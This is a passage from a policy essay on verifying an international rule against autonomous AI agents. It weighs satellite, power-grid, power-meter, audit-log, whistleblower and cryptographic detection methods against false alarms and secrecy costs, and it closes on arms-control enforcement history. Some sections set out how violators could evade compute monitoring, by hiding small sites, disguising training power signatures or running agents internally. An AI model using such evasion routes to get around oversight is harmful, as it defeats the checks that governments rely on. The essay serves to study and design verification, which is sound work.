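The deterrence thresholds so far range from about a 30 percent chance of detection for a modest prize to more than 90 percent for an enormous one, and inspectors may have only a few months to detect the violation. Nobody has enforced a tool-only rule, so no one knows how often inspectors would catch a violator. But researchers have tested or estimated parts of the job, especially the search for hidden chips.

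### Finding hidden computing

The closest thing to a real trial is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China, which began in 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had probably brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000. Outsiders had therefore noticed about 45 percent of the smuggled computing power if the median is right, or about 19 percent if the high estimate is right.

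Those figures include everything that had become public by the end of 2025, however late. An indictment over missing chips also doesn't necessarily lead anyone to the building where they ended up, and detection hasn't stopped the trade. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace chips that were still reaching China, some through universities and others through Southeast Asia. One route involved a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under American scrutiny.

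An inspector could also look for the data centers themselves. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a computing facility can be before a search fails to find it. Seen from above, a data center's most distinctive feature is its cooling equipment.

| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Continuous power | Cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, rare on a building this small |
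| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning, on a unit the size of a shipping container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, and that detection gets much harder below that. Their main evidence is one test of software that classifies satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed the few smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they have sharper images and other sources. But the conclusion assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could not rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

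On the earlier assumptions, training a frontier model from scratch takes nine or ten months on 100,000 H100s, so a violator who did this in secret would be near the top of that range. But DeepSeek needed only 512 chips for 12 days to turn its V3 model into R1. A violator who already has a good model could work in a building that analysts couldn't distinguish from a supermarket in satellite images.

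### Searching the power grid

Electricity data can reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers sites with as few as 16 H100s, the largest cluster that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a site draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses close at night, so their average use is about half their peak. In a sample of 796 metered buildings, fewer than 1 percent had a steady load like a computing site's. Parshall concludes that a 16-chip site with its own meter would almost always stand out.

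This kind of search has a precedent. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using about as much power as 16 H100s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power leaving its substations with the power recorded by its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Part of that drop may have come from growers giving up, which would count as successful deterrence.

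Power data alone can't single out a computing site that is a small part of a much larger electricity user, so inspectors would have to visit. Parshall counts about 235,000 places in the United States that could contain a 16-chip site in this way. A violator that spread a training run of 10^26 operations over two years would need about 130 of them. The chance that a random visit lands on one is 130/235,000, or about 1 in 1,800. After n visits, the chance that inspectors have missed all 130 is roughly

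(1 − 130/235,000)^n,

which falls to 5 percent at about 5,400 visits. Fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would therefore give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within two years. The American agency for workplace safety carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

A bigger run needs more sites, which makes it easier to detect. The first three columns below are Parshall's. The other two come from applying the same method to Gan's 32 percent threshold.

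| Size of run (operations) | Hidden 16-chip sites | Inspections a year for 95% in two years | For 32% in one year | For 32% in one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 6,900 | 82,000 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 690 | 8,300 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 69 | 830 |

These numbers are encouraging for detecting secret frontier training but less so for enforcing a tool-only rule, because teaching an existing model to act as an agent might take 10^24 operations, a tenth of the smallest run in the table. Training at that scale, if done slowly, would need only a couple of sites, which random visits would almost never find.

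The calculation also assumes that inspectors always recognize the chips when they visit a site where chips are hidden. If they recognized them only half the time, they would need roughly twice as many visits. The calculation treats the electricity meters as trustworthy and leaves out power generated off the grid. These assumptions suit a government searching its own territory for a cheating company much better than they suit a treaty, because a state that cheats can also control the company that reads the meters.

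### How much a state could hide

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, considers the harder case of a state that cheats. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all to data centers that each side can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly because large data centers are hard to hide and manufacturers' sales records can be used to trace chips held elsewhere. If China hid the other 1.5 percent, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from those chips.

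The supplement on covert projects to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and both countries were competent. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody later finds them. Although that is a small share of the scenario's total, 1.5 million H100s could perform 10^27 operations in under three weeks on the assumptions used earlier.

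The project would still be slow compared with everyone else. The AI Futures Project guesses that a tenfold cut in computing power would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Gan's square-root rule implies a slowdown of only about 3.2 times, so the Plan A estimate treats small projects as weaker than the calculations in the last section did. But the decade is how long the project would need to gain a decisive advantage in a world that allows very capable AI under supervision. Under a tool-only rule, a violator could have an agent within weeks, and whether the agent gave it a decisive advantage would depend on what its rivals' permitted tools could do.

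The scenario puts the chance that a covert project stays undetected and moves fast enough at less than 10 percent, and the AI Futures Project infers that China would not think it worth trying. That doesn't quite follow, because a violator loses little if its project stays hidden but turns out to be too slow. With Gan's payoffs, a 10 percent chance of a breakout adds 0.07 to the violator's expected payoff, and each percentage point of detection risk subtracts 0.015. The violator would therefore still cheat unless it faced about a 5 percent chance of getting caught, or comparable losses. If a breakout were worth 10 instead of 3.2, deterrence would require a 50 percent chance of getting caught. One reader of the scenario raised a different objection, that China might sign and cheat simply because the agreement slows the United States.

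The estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of chips also deserves some suspicion. The AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude for its estimate of China's total, partly because chips are smuggled and Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. Inspectors with access to sales records would know far more, but they would need to know the total very precisely to notice that 1 percent was missing.

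### Watching declared sites

At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are but need to learn what they are doing. A power meter can help. When thousands of chips train one model together, they all compute and then all exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Chips that answer users' questions have no shared rhythm, because requests of different lengths keep arriving and finishing.

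Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software to pick out this rhythm. It splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how much each frequency stands out in each frame. Real training runs speed up and slow down, so it searches for a path that stays on strong frequencies from frame to frame, with a penalty for every jump. If the average score along the best path is high enough, the software reports training.

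They tested this on simulated readings from a data center that devoted nine-tenths of its computing power to one large job, either training or answering users, and ran several small training jobs in the background. They set the alarm to go off falsely in 1 percent of the five-minute stretches without a large training run. It detected at least 96 percent of large training runs, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of perfectly steady runs but only 23 percent of those with moderate drift. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, and inspectors can install it themselves, so they don't have to trust the operator's equipment.

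Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways in which an operator might disguise training. Only one worked against the software, hiding training in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings at its strongest. Over a full day, the software still detected at least 87 percent of these disguised runs, while wrongly flagging one honest run in a thousand. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing. A meter half as effective would still pass Gan's threshold within a day.

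These results come from a model of a data center, not from readings at a real one, and other equipment with a similar cycle can cause false alarms. But even if the method were much less accurate in practice, it could still be very useful to a government that wanted to know whether a site was training AI.

Even a perfect detector of training would not catch a developer that breaks a tool-only rule by mislabeling a training run or by running an agent internally. A developer that mislabels a run has already told inspectors that it is training something. The meter would confirm this, but it would not show whether the model was learning chemistry or learning to run a company. When a developer runs an agent internally, the chips do the same kind of work that they do for customers, so the meter should correctly show that no training is going on.

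Inspectors therefore need records of the work itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log every job its chips run, with the hours of computing, the type of work, the user, the model and the data. Auditors would check the log, and the company would publish the totals. In one of their examples, research on making models more capable falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing. They concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would face great pressure to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent.

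With an error of 6 percent, a developer with 100,000 H100s could have up to 6,000 chips doing something other than what the log describes. Under Gan's square-root rule, a secret program using those 6,000 chips would run at about a quarter of the speed it would reach with all 100,000. That is a significant constraint on an internal agent, and a tighter one than a power meter can provide.

The log might also help to identify internal agents directly, because it separates the company's own use of its models from its customers'. An account that makes thousands of requests an hour, all night, is probably automated, but it could belong to an ordinary program that sorts documents, which a tool-only rule would allow. To tell the difference, auditors would need the developer's permission to read some of what the model wrote.

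*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, finds that the technical tools for checking what chips are doing aren't ready for use. A pause on training that began today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Astral Codex Ten expects the verification tools that Plan A needs to take another one or two years. A government that wants a pause can accept the shutdown in the meantime, but a shutdown would defeat the purpose of a tool-only rule, which is to keep AI tools running.

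### What people give away

Anyone working on a secret project might also reveal it. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Lisa Thiergart included whistleblower protections and human intelligence in their 2025 catalogue of verification methods, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Using small sites doesn't remove this risk. Parshall estimates that just repairing the servers at 130 sites would occupy one or two people full-time, and electricians, internet providers and building staff might notice the installations too.

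Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance of a leak is then 5 percent a year if 50 people know and 39 percent if 500 know. The higher figure passes Gan's threshold if the response window is at least about ten months.

Past weapons programs suggest that this may be far too optimistic for some countries. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons and then ran a secret program behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked there, so at one leak per thousand people a year, there should have been at least one leak a month. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. South Africa built six nuclear bombs even though other governments had long suspected a program,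 and it announced this in 1993, after taking the bombs apart.

Outsiders found some other programs in time. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, while it was still under construction. Western intelligence agencies had followed a second Iranian plant, at Fordow, for several years when the American, British and French leaders exposed it in 2009, before it was running. Syria began building a reactor in about 2001, and Israel identified and bombed it in 2007.

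These are famous cases, and nobody can count the programs that were never discovered. Even the successful detections took years. If the average wait for a finding were four years, the formula used earlier gives a 14 percent chance of a finding within seven months and a 2 percent chance within one month. Natanz and the Syrian reactor were found in time because enrichment plants and reactors are slow to build, which may not be true of an AI agent.

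Secret work is probably more likely to leak from AI companies in open societies than it was from Biopreparat. Engineers at these companies often change employers, talk to journalists and disagree publicly about safety, and many would be alarmed by an illegal agent. A legal right to report violations, with protection and perhaps a reward, could raise the odds of detection further at fairly low cost. But detecting work at a state laboratory in a closed country would depend mostly on intelligence agencies.

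### Combining weak signals

These methods could reach the threshold together even if none does alone. Suppose that satellites, electricity data, chip sales records, whistleblowers and intercepted messages each have a 10 percent chance a year of exposing a hidden project. If the chances are independent, the probability that the project escapes all five for a year is 0.9^5, or 59 percent, so the chance of discovery is 41 percent. Over three years, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79 percent.

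This calculation is probably too optimistic, because the methods' chances of detection are unlikely to be independent. A violator who is careful about one thing tends to be careful about the rest. Suppose each method has an 18 percent chance a year of exposing a careless violator and a 2 percent chance of exposing a careful one, and half of violators are careful. The average chance per method is still 10 percent, but the combined chance of detection falls to 36 percent in the first year and 61 percent over three years. For a careful violator, the combined chance is only 10 percent in the first year, and careful violators are more likely to have a serious project.

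Detection also takes time. Even if five methods are fully independent and each has a 10 percent chance per year of detecting secret development, their combined chance is about 4 percent after one month and 26 percent after seven. It takes almost nine months to reach 32 percent. If the response window is shorter than that, inspectors need better methods, or more of them, to reach 32 percent in time.

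Weak signals help more when they tell inspectors where to look. Suppose that 1 large electricity user in 1,000 hides a project, and that each of several warning signs, such as a steady load at night or an unexplained purchase of network equipment, is five times as common at a guilty site as at an innocent one. If the signs are independent, a site with three of them has about an 11 percent chance of being guilty, and a site with five has a 76 percent chance. Inspectors who started with those sites would find far more than inspectors who picked at random. In Parshall's calculation, evidence that ruled out nine-tenths of the 235,000 candidates without losing any real ones would cut the necessary visits by nine-tenths as well. (It would also bring inspectors to the doors of innocent companies, at some cost to everyone.)

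But combining signals raises the chance of discovery only if they can reveal the same violation. Mauricio Baker and colleagues pointed out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a violator will pick the route that inspectors watch least. If two of the five methods cover declared sites and three cover hidden ones, the yearly chance of discovery is 19 percent at a declared site and 27 percent at a hidden one. The violator would therefore choose a declared site and face a 19 percent chance of discovery, instead of the 41 percent chance if all five methods applied.

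This holds only roughly, because violators differ in which routes they can take. A small company can't build a secret data center in a mountain, and an army may not want its agent on the servers of a company with thousands of employees. But a government should still judge the regime by how well it covers the least-covered route that a capable violator could take. A regime with satellites, meters, cameras and auditors can still be weak if they all monitor only training runs.

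### The odds for each violation

Inspectors could very probably establish that a declared site was training a model. To recognize mislabelled training, they would also need to see the problems the model practiced on and test the resulting model. With that access and a training run of several months, a one-in-three chance of detecting it in time seems achievable, though nobody has measured it. The chance would be lower if the model was declared as a coding tool, because developers have honest reasons to train those on long tasks. Without access to the training problems, inspectors would have little evidence beyond the developer's own account.

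Current methods are worst at detecting an internal agent. Satellites and power meters are almost no help, the developer already has the chips, and there can be only weeks in which to detect the violation. The remaining sources of evidence are employees and audited logs. If 500 people at a company knew about an agent and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of revealing it, the chance of a leak within a month would be only about 4 percent. Well-audited logs could do much better because they would produce evidence every day, but companies would first have to build the logging systems, and governments would have to compel them to open the records. Until then, the chance of detection in such a short period seems unlikely to reach even 32 percent.

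The odds of detecting a hidden project depend mainly on its size and who runs it. A company that tried to assemble 100,000 H100s in secret would leave traces in sales records, satellite images and electricity data, and would probably get caught in time. A state that hid 10,000 might or might not get caught in time. A project with 1,000 chips and a stolen or published model could well escape notice for as long as it needed, particularly in a country that foreign inspectors can't search freely. This is less worrying because a project that small can also do the least with its agent.

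A leading developer would therefore choose an internal agent, and a state without a leading developer would choose a small hidden project. Existing research covers these two options least. Koopmanschap and Barten found that eight proposals for international agreements concentrated on controlling known sites and paid less attention to acquisition and hidden capacity. Even the work on known sites is mostly about training.

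### Regulating inputs instead of agency

Since agency is so hard to observe, governments might do better to regulate something they can measure, such as computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the usual reasons for this choice. Large-scale AI development needs a lot of physical equipment, which inspectors can find and count. Governments can also withhold this equipment in a way they can't withhold data or algorithms.

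The supply of new chips is especially easy to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only ASML makes the lithography machines. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a declared site, they would only have to search for hidden chips made before the agreement, and those would slowly wear out or become obsolete. Chips have been smuggled into China under controls that cover sales but don't track the chips afterwards.

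Research into better agents could continue under almost any limit on chips, though. Peter Barnett, a colleague of Scher's, studied a set of algorithmic innovations behind modern language models and found that about half of them needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, too few for any inspection system to find. Each improvement lowers the amount of computing that a dangerous agent needs, so a limit that works this year might be much too high in three years. A lower limit is harder to enforce because inspectors have many more places to search.

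Running many agents still takes many chips, no matter where the agents came from. A limit on computing is therefore most useful if a significant violation requires many agents, and least useful if one brilliant agent would be enough.

It also does nothing about an internal agent on declared chips, unless the rule covers how developers divide their computing. A government could limit the share a developer may spend on its own use of its models, whatever the purpose. Auditors would then need to establish only whether the work was for customers, not whether a person was directing it. Suppose the limit was 10 percent and the audit could be wrong by 6 percent of the total. An internal agent could then use at most 16 percent of the developer's chips and, under Gan's rule, would work at 40 percent of the speed it would have with all of them.

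A shared computing allowance would not stop a company from developing an agent in secret, and it would annoy every engineer who uses the permitted tools, because their work would draw on the same allowance. Companies might also sell computing to friendly customers who did the forbidden work for them, so auditors would have to check the largest accounts. But auditors could enforce the allowance with records they would need anyway. For a leading developer, where the window is shortest and the meters are least useful, slowing the secret work may be more realistic than finding it quickly.

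## False alarms, secrecy and the cost of monitoring

If the chance of detection is too low, inspectors could raise it by testing more sites, testing them more often and acting on weaker evidence. But they would also accuse more parties that had complied, learn more of their secrets and spend more money. Any of these can put countries off an agreement they would otherwise have kept.

### Why most findings would be false

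Suppose inspectors test 1,000 sites, one of which is secretly developing an agent. The test catches a violator 90 percent of the time and gives a false alarm at 1 percent of honest sites. It will probably flag the violator, but also about ten honest sites. The chance that any flagged site is the violator is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 9.99), or about 8 percent.

Repeating the test every month would almost certainly catch the violator within the year, but it would also produce about 120 false alarms. A more sensitive test might catch 99 percent of violators but flag 5 percent of honest sites, or about 50. A flagged site would then have only a 2 percent chance of being guilty.

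Doctors deal with this problem by following a screening test with a biopsy. If inspectors had a second test that was as accurate as the original one and made unrelated mistakes, a site that failed both would have an 89 percent chance of being guilty. (The chance of catching the violator would drop to 81 percent, since it would have to fail twice.)

For agents, the mistakes would probably be related, because a lot of permitted work resembles agent development. A company that trains a coding tool on long tasks might fail a test of its training problems and a test of its finished model for the same reason. If half of the honest sites that failed one test also failed the other, a site that failed both would have only a 14 percent chance of being guilty. Such work would also increase the number of false alarms. If 100 of the 1,000 sites trained coding tools, and the test flagged 30 percent of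 those and 1 percent of the other honest sites, each round would produce about 39 false alarms.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to give up the civilian ones. Daley borrows their comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is hard to mistake for anything else, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. He places large AI training clusters somewhere between the two. Agents seem closer to the fermenter. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues note that classifying what chips are doing is very difficult, even with good data and when nobody is hiding anything. They describe the verification of agents as underexplored.

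### How false alarms affect deterrence

A party that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. Suppose that a compliant party has a chance q of wrongful punishment, and that punishment leaves any party with R, whether or not it cheated. Complying is then worth C − q(C − R) on average, and the deterrence threshold becomes

p ≥ (T − C + q(C − R)) / (T − R).

With Gan's payoffs and a q of 10 percent, this is 0.85 / 2.2, so the threshold rises from 32 to 39 percent.

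In this formula, p is a violator's total chance of punishment, including punishment for something it didn't do. A violator that also runs honest sites may face the same risk of false alarms there as anyone else. If so, false alarms account for the extra seven percentage points, and inspectors still need only a 32 percent chance of finding the real violation. But a violator that knows what sets off false alarms can avoid them, and then inspectors need a 39 percent chance.

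Small error rates add up over many tests. The power-meter software described earlier wrongly flagged an honest site about one day in a thousand. If inspectors ran it every day and the errors were independent, an honest site would have a 31 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Similarly, if a test is wrong at 1 percent of honest sites, a country with 300 of them has a 95 percent chance that at least one will fail. If a single failure ended the agreement, complying would be worth only 1.07 in Gan's example, compared with 1.0 for an open race.

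Heavier penalties only partly solve the problem. Let F be how much worse off a party is after punishment than if it had complied without being accused. To deter cheating, F must be at least (1 − p)(T − C) / (p − q). But for countries to prefer the agreement to an open race, F can't exceed (C − R) / q, because honest members will sometimes be punished too. With Gan's payoffs and a 40 percent chance of punishment for cheating, the limits are as follows.

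| Chance of wrongful punishment | Smallest penalty that deters | Largest penalty members would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 30 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 15 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 35% | 8.4 | 4.3 |

At 35 percent, any penalty large enough to deter cheating would also drive honest countries away. Better detection lowers the smallest penalty that works. Fewer false alarms do the same, and they also raise the largest penalty that members will tolerate. No penalty would deter cheating if inspectors accused honest parties as often as violators.

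False alarms can also end an agreement that both sides are keeping. Gan assumes that every finding is true and that the other country responds by resuming development. If each of two honest countries instead had a 10 percent chance every year of a false alarm that led its rival to resume, the agreement would have a 35 percent chance of lasting five years.

### What else inspectors would learn

Giving inspectors more access would clear up many false alarms. An inspector who could read the training problems, test the model and question the engineers could often tell within days whether a company was building a coding tool or a general agent. But countries have good reasons to refuse that much access.

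Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring can also reveal information that makes the inspected country less secure. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough access to deter the inspected country from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more access than the inspected country can safely give, no agreement is possible. In their model, if access revealed nothing else of value, the two sides could always reach a deal, however much they could gain by cheating, because they could agree on near-perfect monitoring.

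Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, meaning to restart them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and some of the palaces that inspectors wanted to search were his homes. The United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. This false alarm, caused by secrecy, contributed to the war in 2003.

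Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies and newspapers could count without anyone's permission. They failed to limit air forces, partly because a factory that built civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Checking compliance would have required intrusive inspections, and Britain feared these would reveal how poorly prepared it was for war. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could instead have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have been easier to check but very costly to the economy. A ban on every strong AI model, including tools, would likewise be easier to check but costly to the economy.

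Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races they examined account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries. But a few case studies can't establish how often secrecy was the decisive obstacle, and earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals willing to sign agreements they would previously have avoided, including some with intensive verification.

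The conflict between access and secrecy looks severe for a tool-only rule. Inspectors can count a company's chips without learning much about its methods, but to tell an agent from a tool they may need to see the company's training problems and some of its models' output, which are among its most valuable secrets. The same machines may also do military work. If inspections leaked the leader's methods, they would help the follower catch up and shorten the response window.

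AMC Insights (2026), a publication of the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, suggests that less intrusive measures are the most feasible for AI. It finds that in past arms control, more dangerous weapons only sometimes received more oversight. Unfortunately, the measures that countries will accept most readily mostly can't distinguish agents from tools.

### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

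Daley argues that solving one part of this problem can make another part worse. A country that fears what inspectors might infer will give them less data. Its rival is then less sure that the country is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the inspected country more fearful.

Better technology doesn't necessarily make verification easier, because a country may offer less access as its rival gets better at analyzing the records it collects. Software that can detect a forbidden training run in a site's records may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how much computing the country could mobilize in a crisis. The inspected country also has to worry about what future software might extract from records its rival has stored.

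Better monitoring can also make agreement easier. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of the first SALT talks to satellites, which had improved since a similar American proposal failed in 1964. But satellites work without the other side's consent. Daley's argument is strongest for monitoring that requires consent, and a tool-only rule would depend on such monitoring because satellites can't detect whether a model is acting as an agent.

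Technical uncertainty also gives opponents of an agreement an easy argument. In the debates before the 1963 test-ban treaty, they could point out that a country might muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method could work, but how well depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a tool-only rule could raise even more objections, some of them correct, because there are many ways to hide an agent. Daley proposes that experts from both sides test evasion methods together before negotiating positions become fixed, and publish their conclusions without the details.

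### Checking data without revealing it

The negotiators of the INF Treaty partly solved the problem of secrecy. They ruled out letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but gave them a sensor at a Soviet missile plant that could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that cryptography could do something similar for AI. With "privacy-preserving" methods, a company runs an agreed program on its private data, and the inspector sees only the result and proof that the company used the right program and data. Unlike a human inspector, the program retains nothing else from the data. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated such an exchange with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Some recent Nvidia chips support the underlying technology, confidential computing, which keeps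 data hidden even while a chip processes it.

Harack and colleagues describe a more ambitious system for rival states. As a developer's machines work, they produce cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that can later be used to check whether the data has been changed, without revealing it. The developer then takes the data to a neutral data center that both countries have helped to build and secure. Computers there check the data against the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the verdict. The inspecting country can also keep its tests secret so that the developer can't prepare for them. Under a tool-only rule, a test might measure how long the training tasks were, or search a model's records for work that no person directed.

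No such system exists yet, but one that worked would weaken the link between access and espionage on which both Coe and Vaynman's argument and Daley's depend. Harack concedes that confidential computing was not designed to resist a great power, and that betting against the United States or China might be foolhardy. Harack and colleagues also consider placing devices on a data center's network to record commitments for all its traffic. They think inspectors could get devices outside the chips working within months, but the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unknown. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-center computing today, though it should be possible after five years of serious effort. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that could be added to existing data centers, but the paper is a working draft, and Cankaya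 invites experts to find its mistakes.

Even a perfect system of this kind would cover only the machines that inspectors know about. It would also need a test that could distinguish an agent from a tool, and encryption would not make that test more accurate. Harack and colleagues ask whether people would have to step in when an automated check gave an ambiguous result. They have rare cases in mind, but if a test produces ten false alarms for each violator, someone will often have to look at an honest company's private data to clear it. Daley adds that no cryptographic protocol can determine how much remaining risk a government should accept.

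Still, the technology could make a large difference at declared sites. A company that would never let foreign inspectors read its training data might let a program check it every day, and all those checks together would reveal fewer secrets than a single human visit does now.

### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

In Gan's model, each country's payoff is 2.5 under mutual compliance, before subtracting the cost of monitoring, and 1.0 in an open race. If monitoring costs a country more than the difference of 1.5, it would rather race.

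Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 times the monthly rate of findings. At the start of the pause, deterrence requires 0.032 findings a month, which costs 0.86. The same deterrence costs more as chips accumulate, because the response window shrinks.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | What complying is worth after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
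| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The highest rate of inspection each country will accept is 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 findings a month. That rate deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months long. The window falls below this length at month 18.9, after which both countries would rather race than continue the inspections. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but only at a higher rate than either country would accept.

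If monitoring cost twice as much, the window would have to be at least 13.8 months long. It is only 12 months at the start, so the countries would never sign. If monitoring cost half as much, the necessary window would fall to about 3.4 months, and the agreement could last until month 31.8. It would end then because of timing rather than cost, since a violator would no longer have time to catch up before Gan's pause is due to finish at month 36.

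The dates also depend on other assumptions. If a country needs one month to respond to a finding, cooperation lasts only until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9. Cooperation also ends at month 10.9 if computing capacity doubles every three months instead of six. Sharing the same safety research extends cooperation to month 25.5. The closely matched rivals described earlier, whose window starts at 4.4 months, cannot reach an agreement at the original cost, but they could at least begin one at half that cost.

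None of these dates is a forecast. The figure of 27 is illustrative, and it makes monitoring use up more than half of the gain from the agreement on the day it begins. Coe and Vaynman consider such a burden unusual. They say inspection budgets are typically negligible compared with the costs of arming and conflict, and suspect that money alone rarely prevents a deal. That seems right for AI too, since even several thousand inspections a year would cost little compared with what companies spend on data centers.

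Gan counts only resources as the cost of monitoring. Gan's limit is more plausible if the cost also includes burdens such as delays to honest work, leaked secrets and false alarms. A 10 percent chance of wrongful punishment would reduce the gain from the agreement from 1.5 to 1.35. Even if violators faced the same false alarms, so that inspectors didn't need to find more real violations, cooperation would end at about month 16 instead of month 18.9.

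A tool-only rule could reach the limit sooner than a pause, because its response window may be shorter. The earlier guess for a leading developer's window was one to seven months, and nearly all of that range is too short at Gan's monitoring cost. With a one-month window, monitoring would have to cost about a seventh as much for countries to accept it. But a rule that permits good tools also gives members more to protect. If better tools raised the value of complying to 2.8, as in the earlier example, countries could afford enough monitoring for any window longer than about three months.

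## What happens after a violation is found

Monitoring is useful only if somebody acts on what inspectors find. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this argument in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "After Detection—What?", when governments were focused on detecting secret nuclear tests. He wrote that even a very high chance of detection won't deter a country that "thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*).

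Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. That left military responses, which he had already divided into two kinds in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). Restorative measures return the injured country to the position it would have been in without the agreement. Punitive measures, such as a lasting military buildup, leave the violator worse off than if there had been no agreement, but the injured country has to pay for them and accept a more dangerous rivalry.

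Iklé doubted that restoration alone would deter much, and summed up the cheat's view of it as "heads you lose, tails we're even." But how much it deters depends on how much the violator valued the agreement. In Gan's example, a violator loses 1.5 if the agreement merely ends. A violator that would be just as happy without the agreement loses nothing. There is a well-documented case of each kind of violator.

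### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted defenses against nuclear missiles. A large radar deep inside a country could help guide such defenses, so the two sides agreed to build new early-warning radars only at their borders, facing outward. In July 1983, an American satellite spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Construction had started several years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984).

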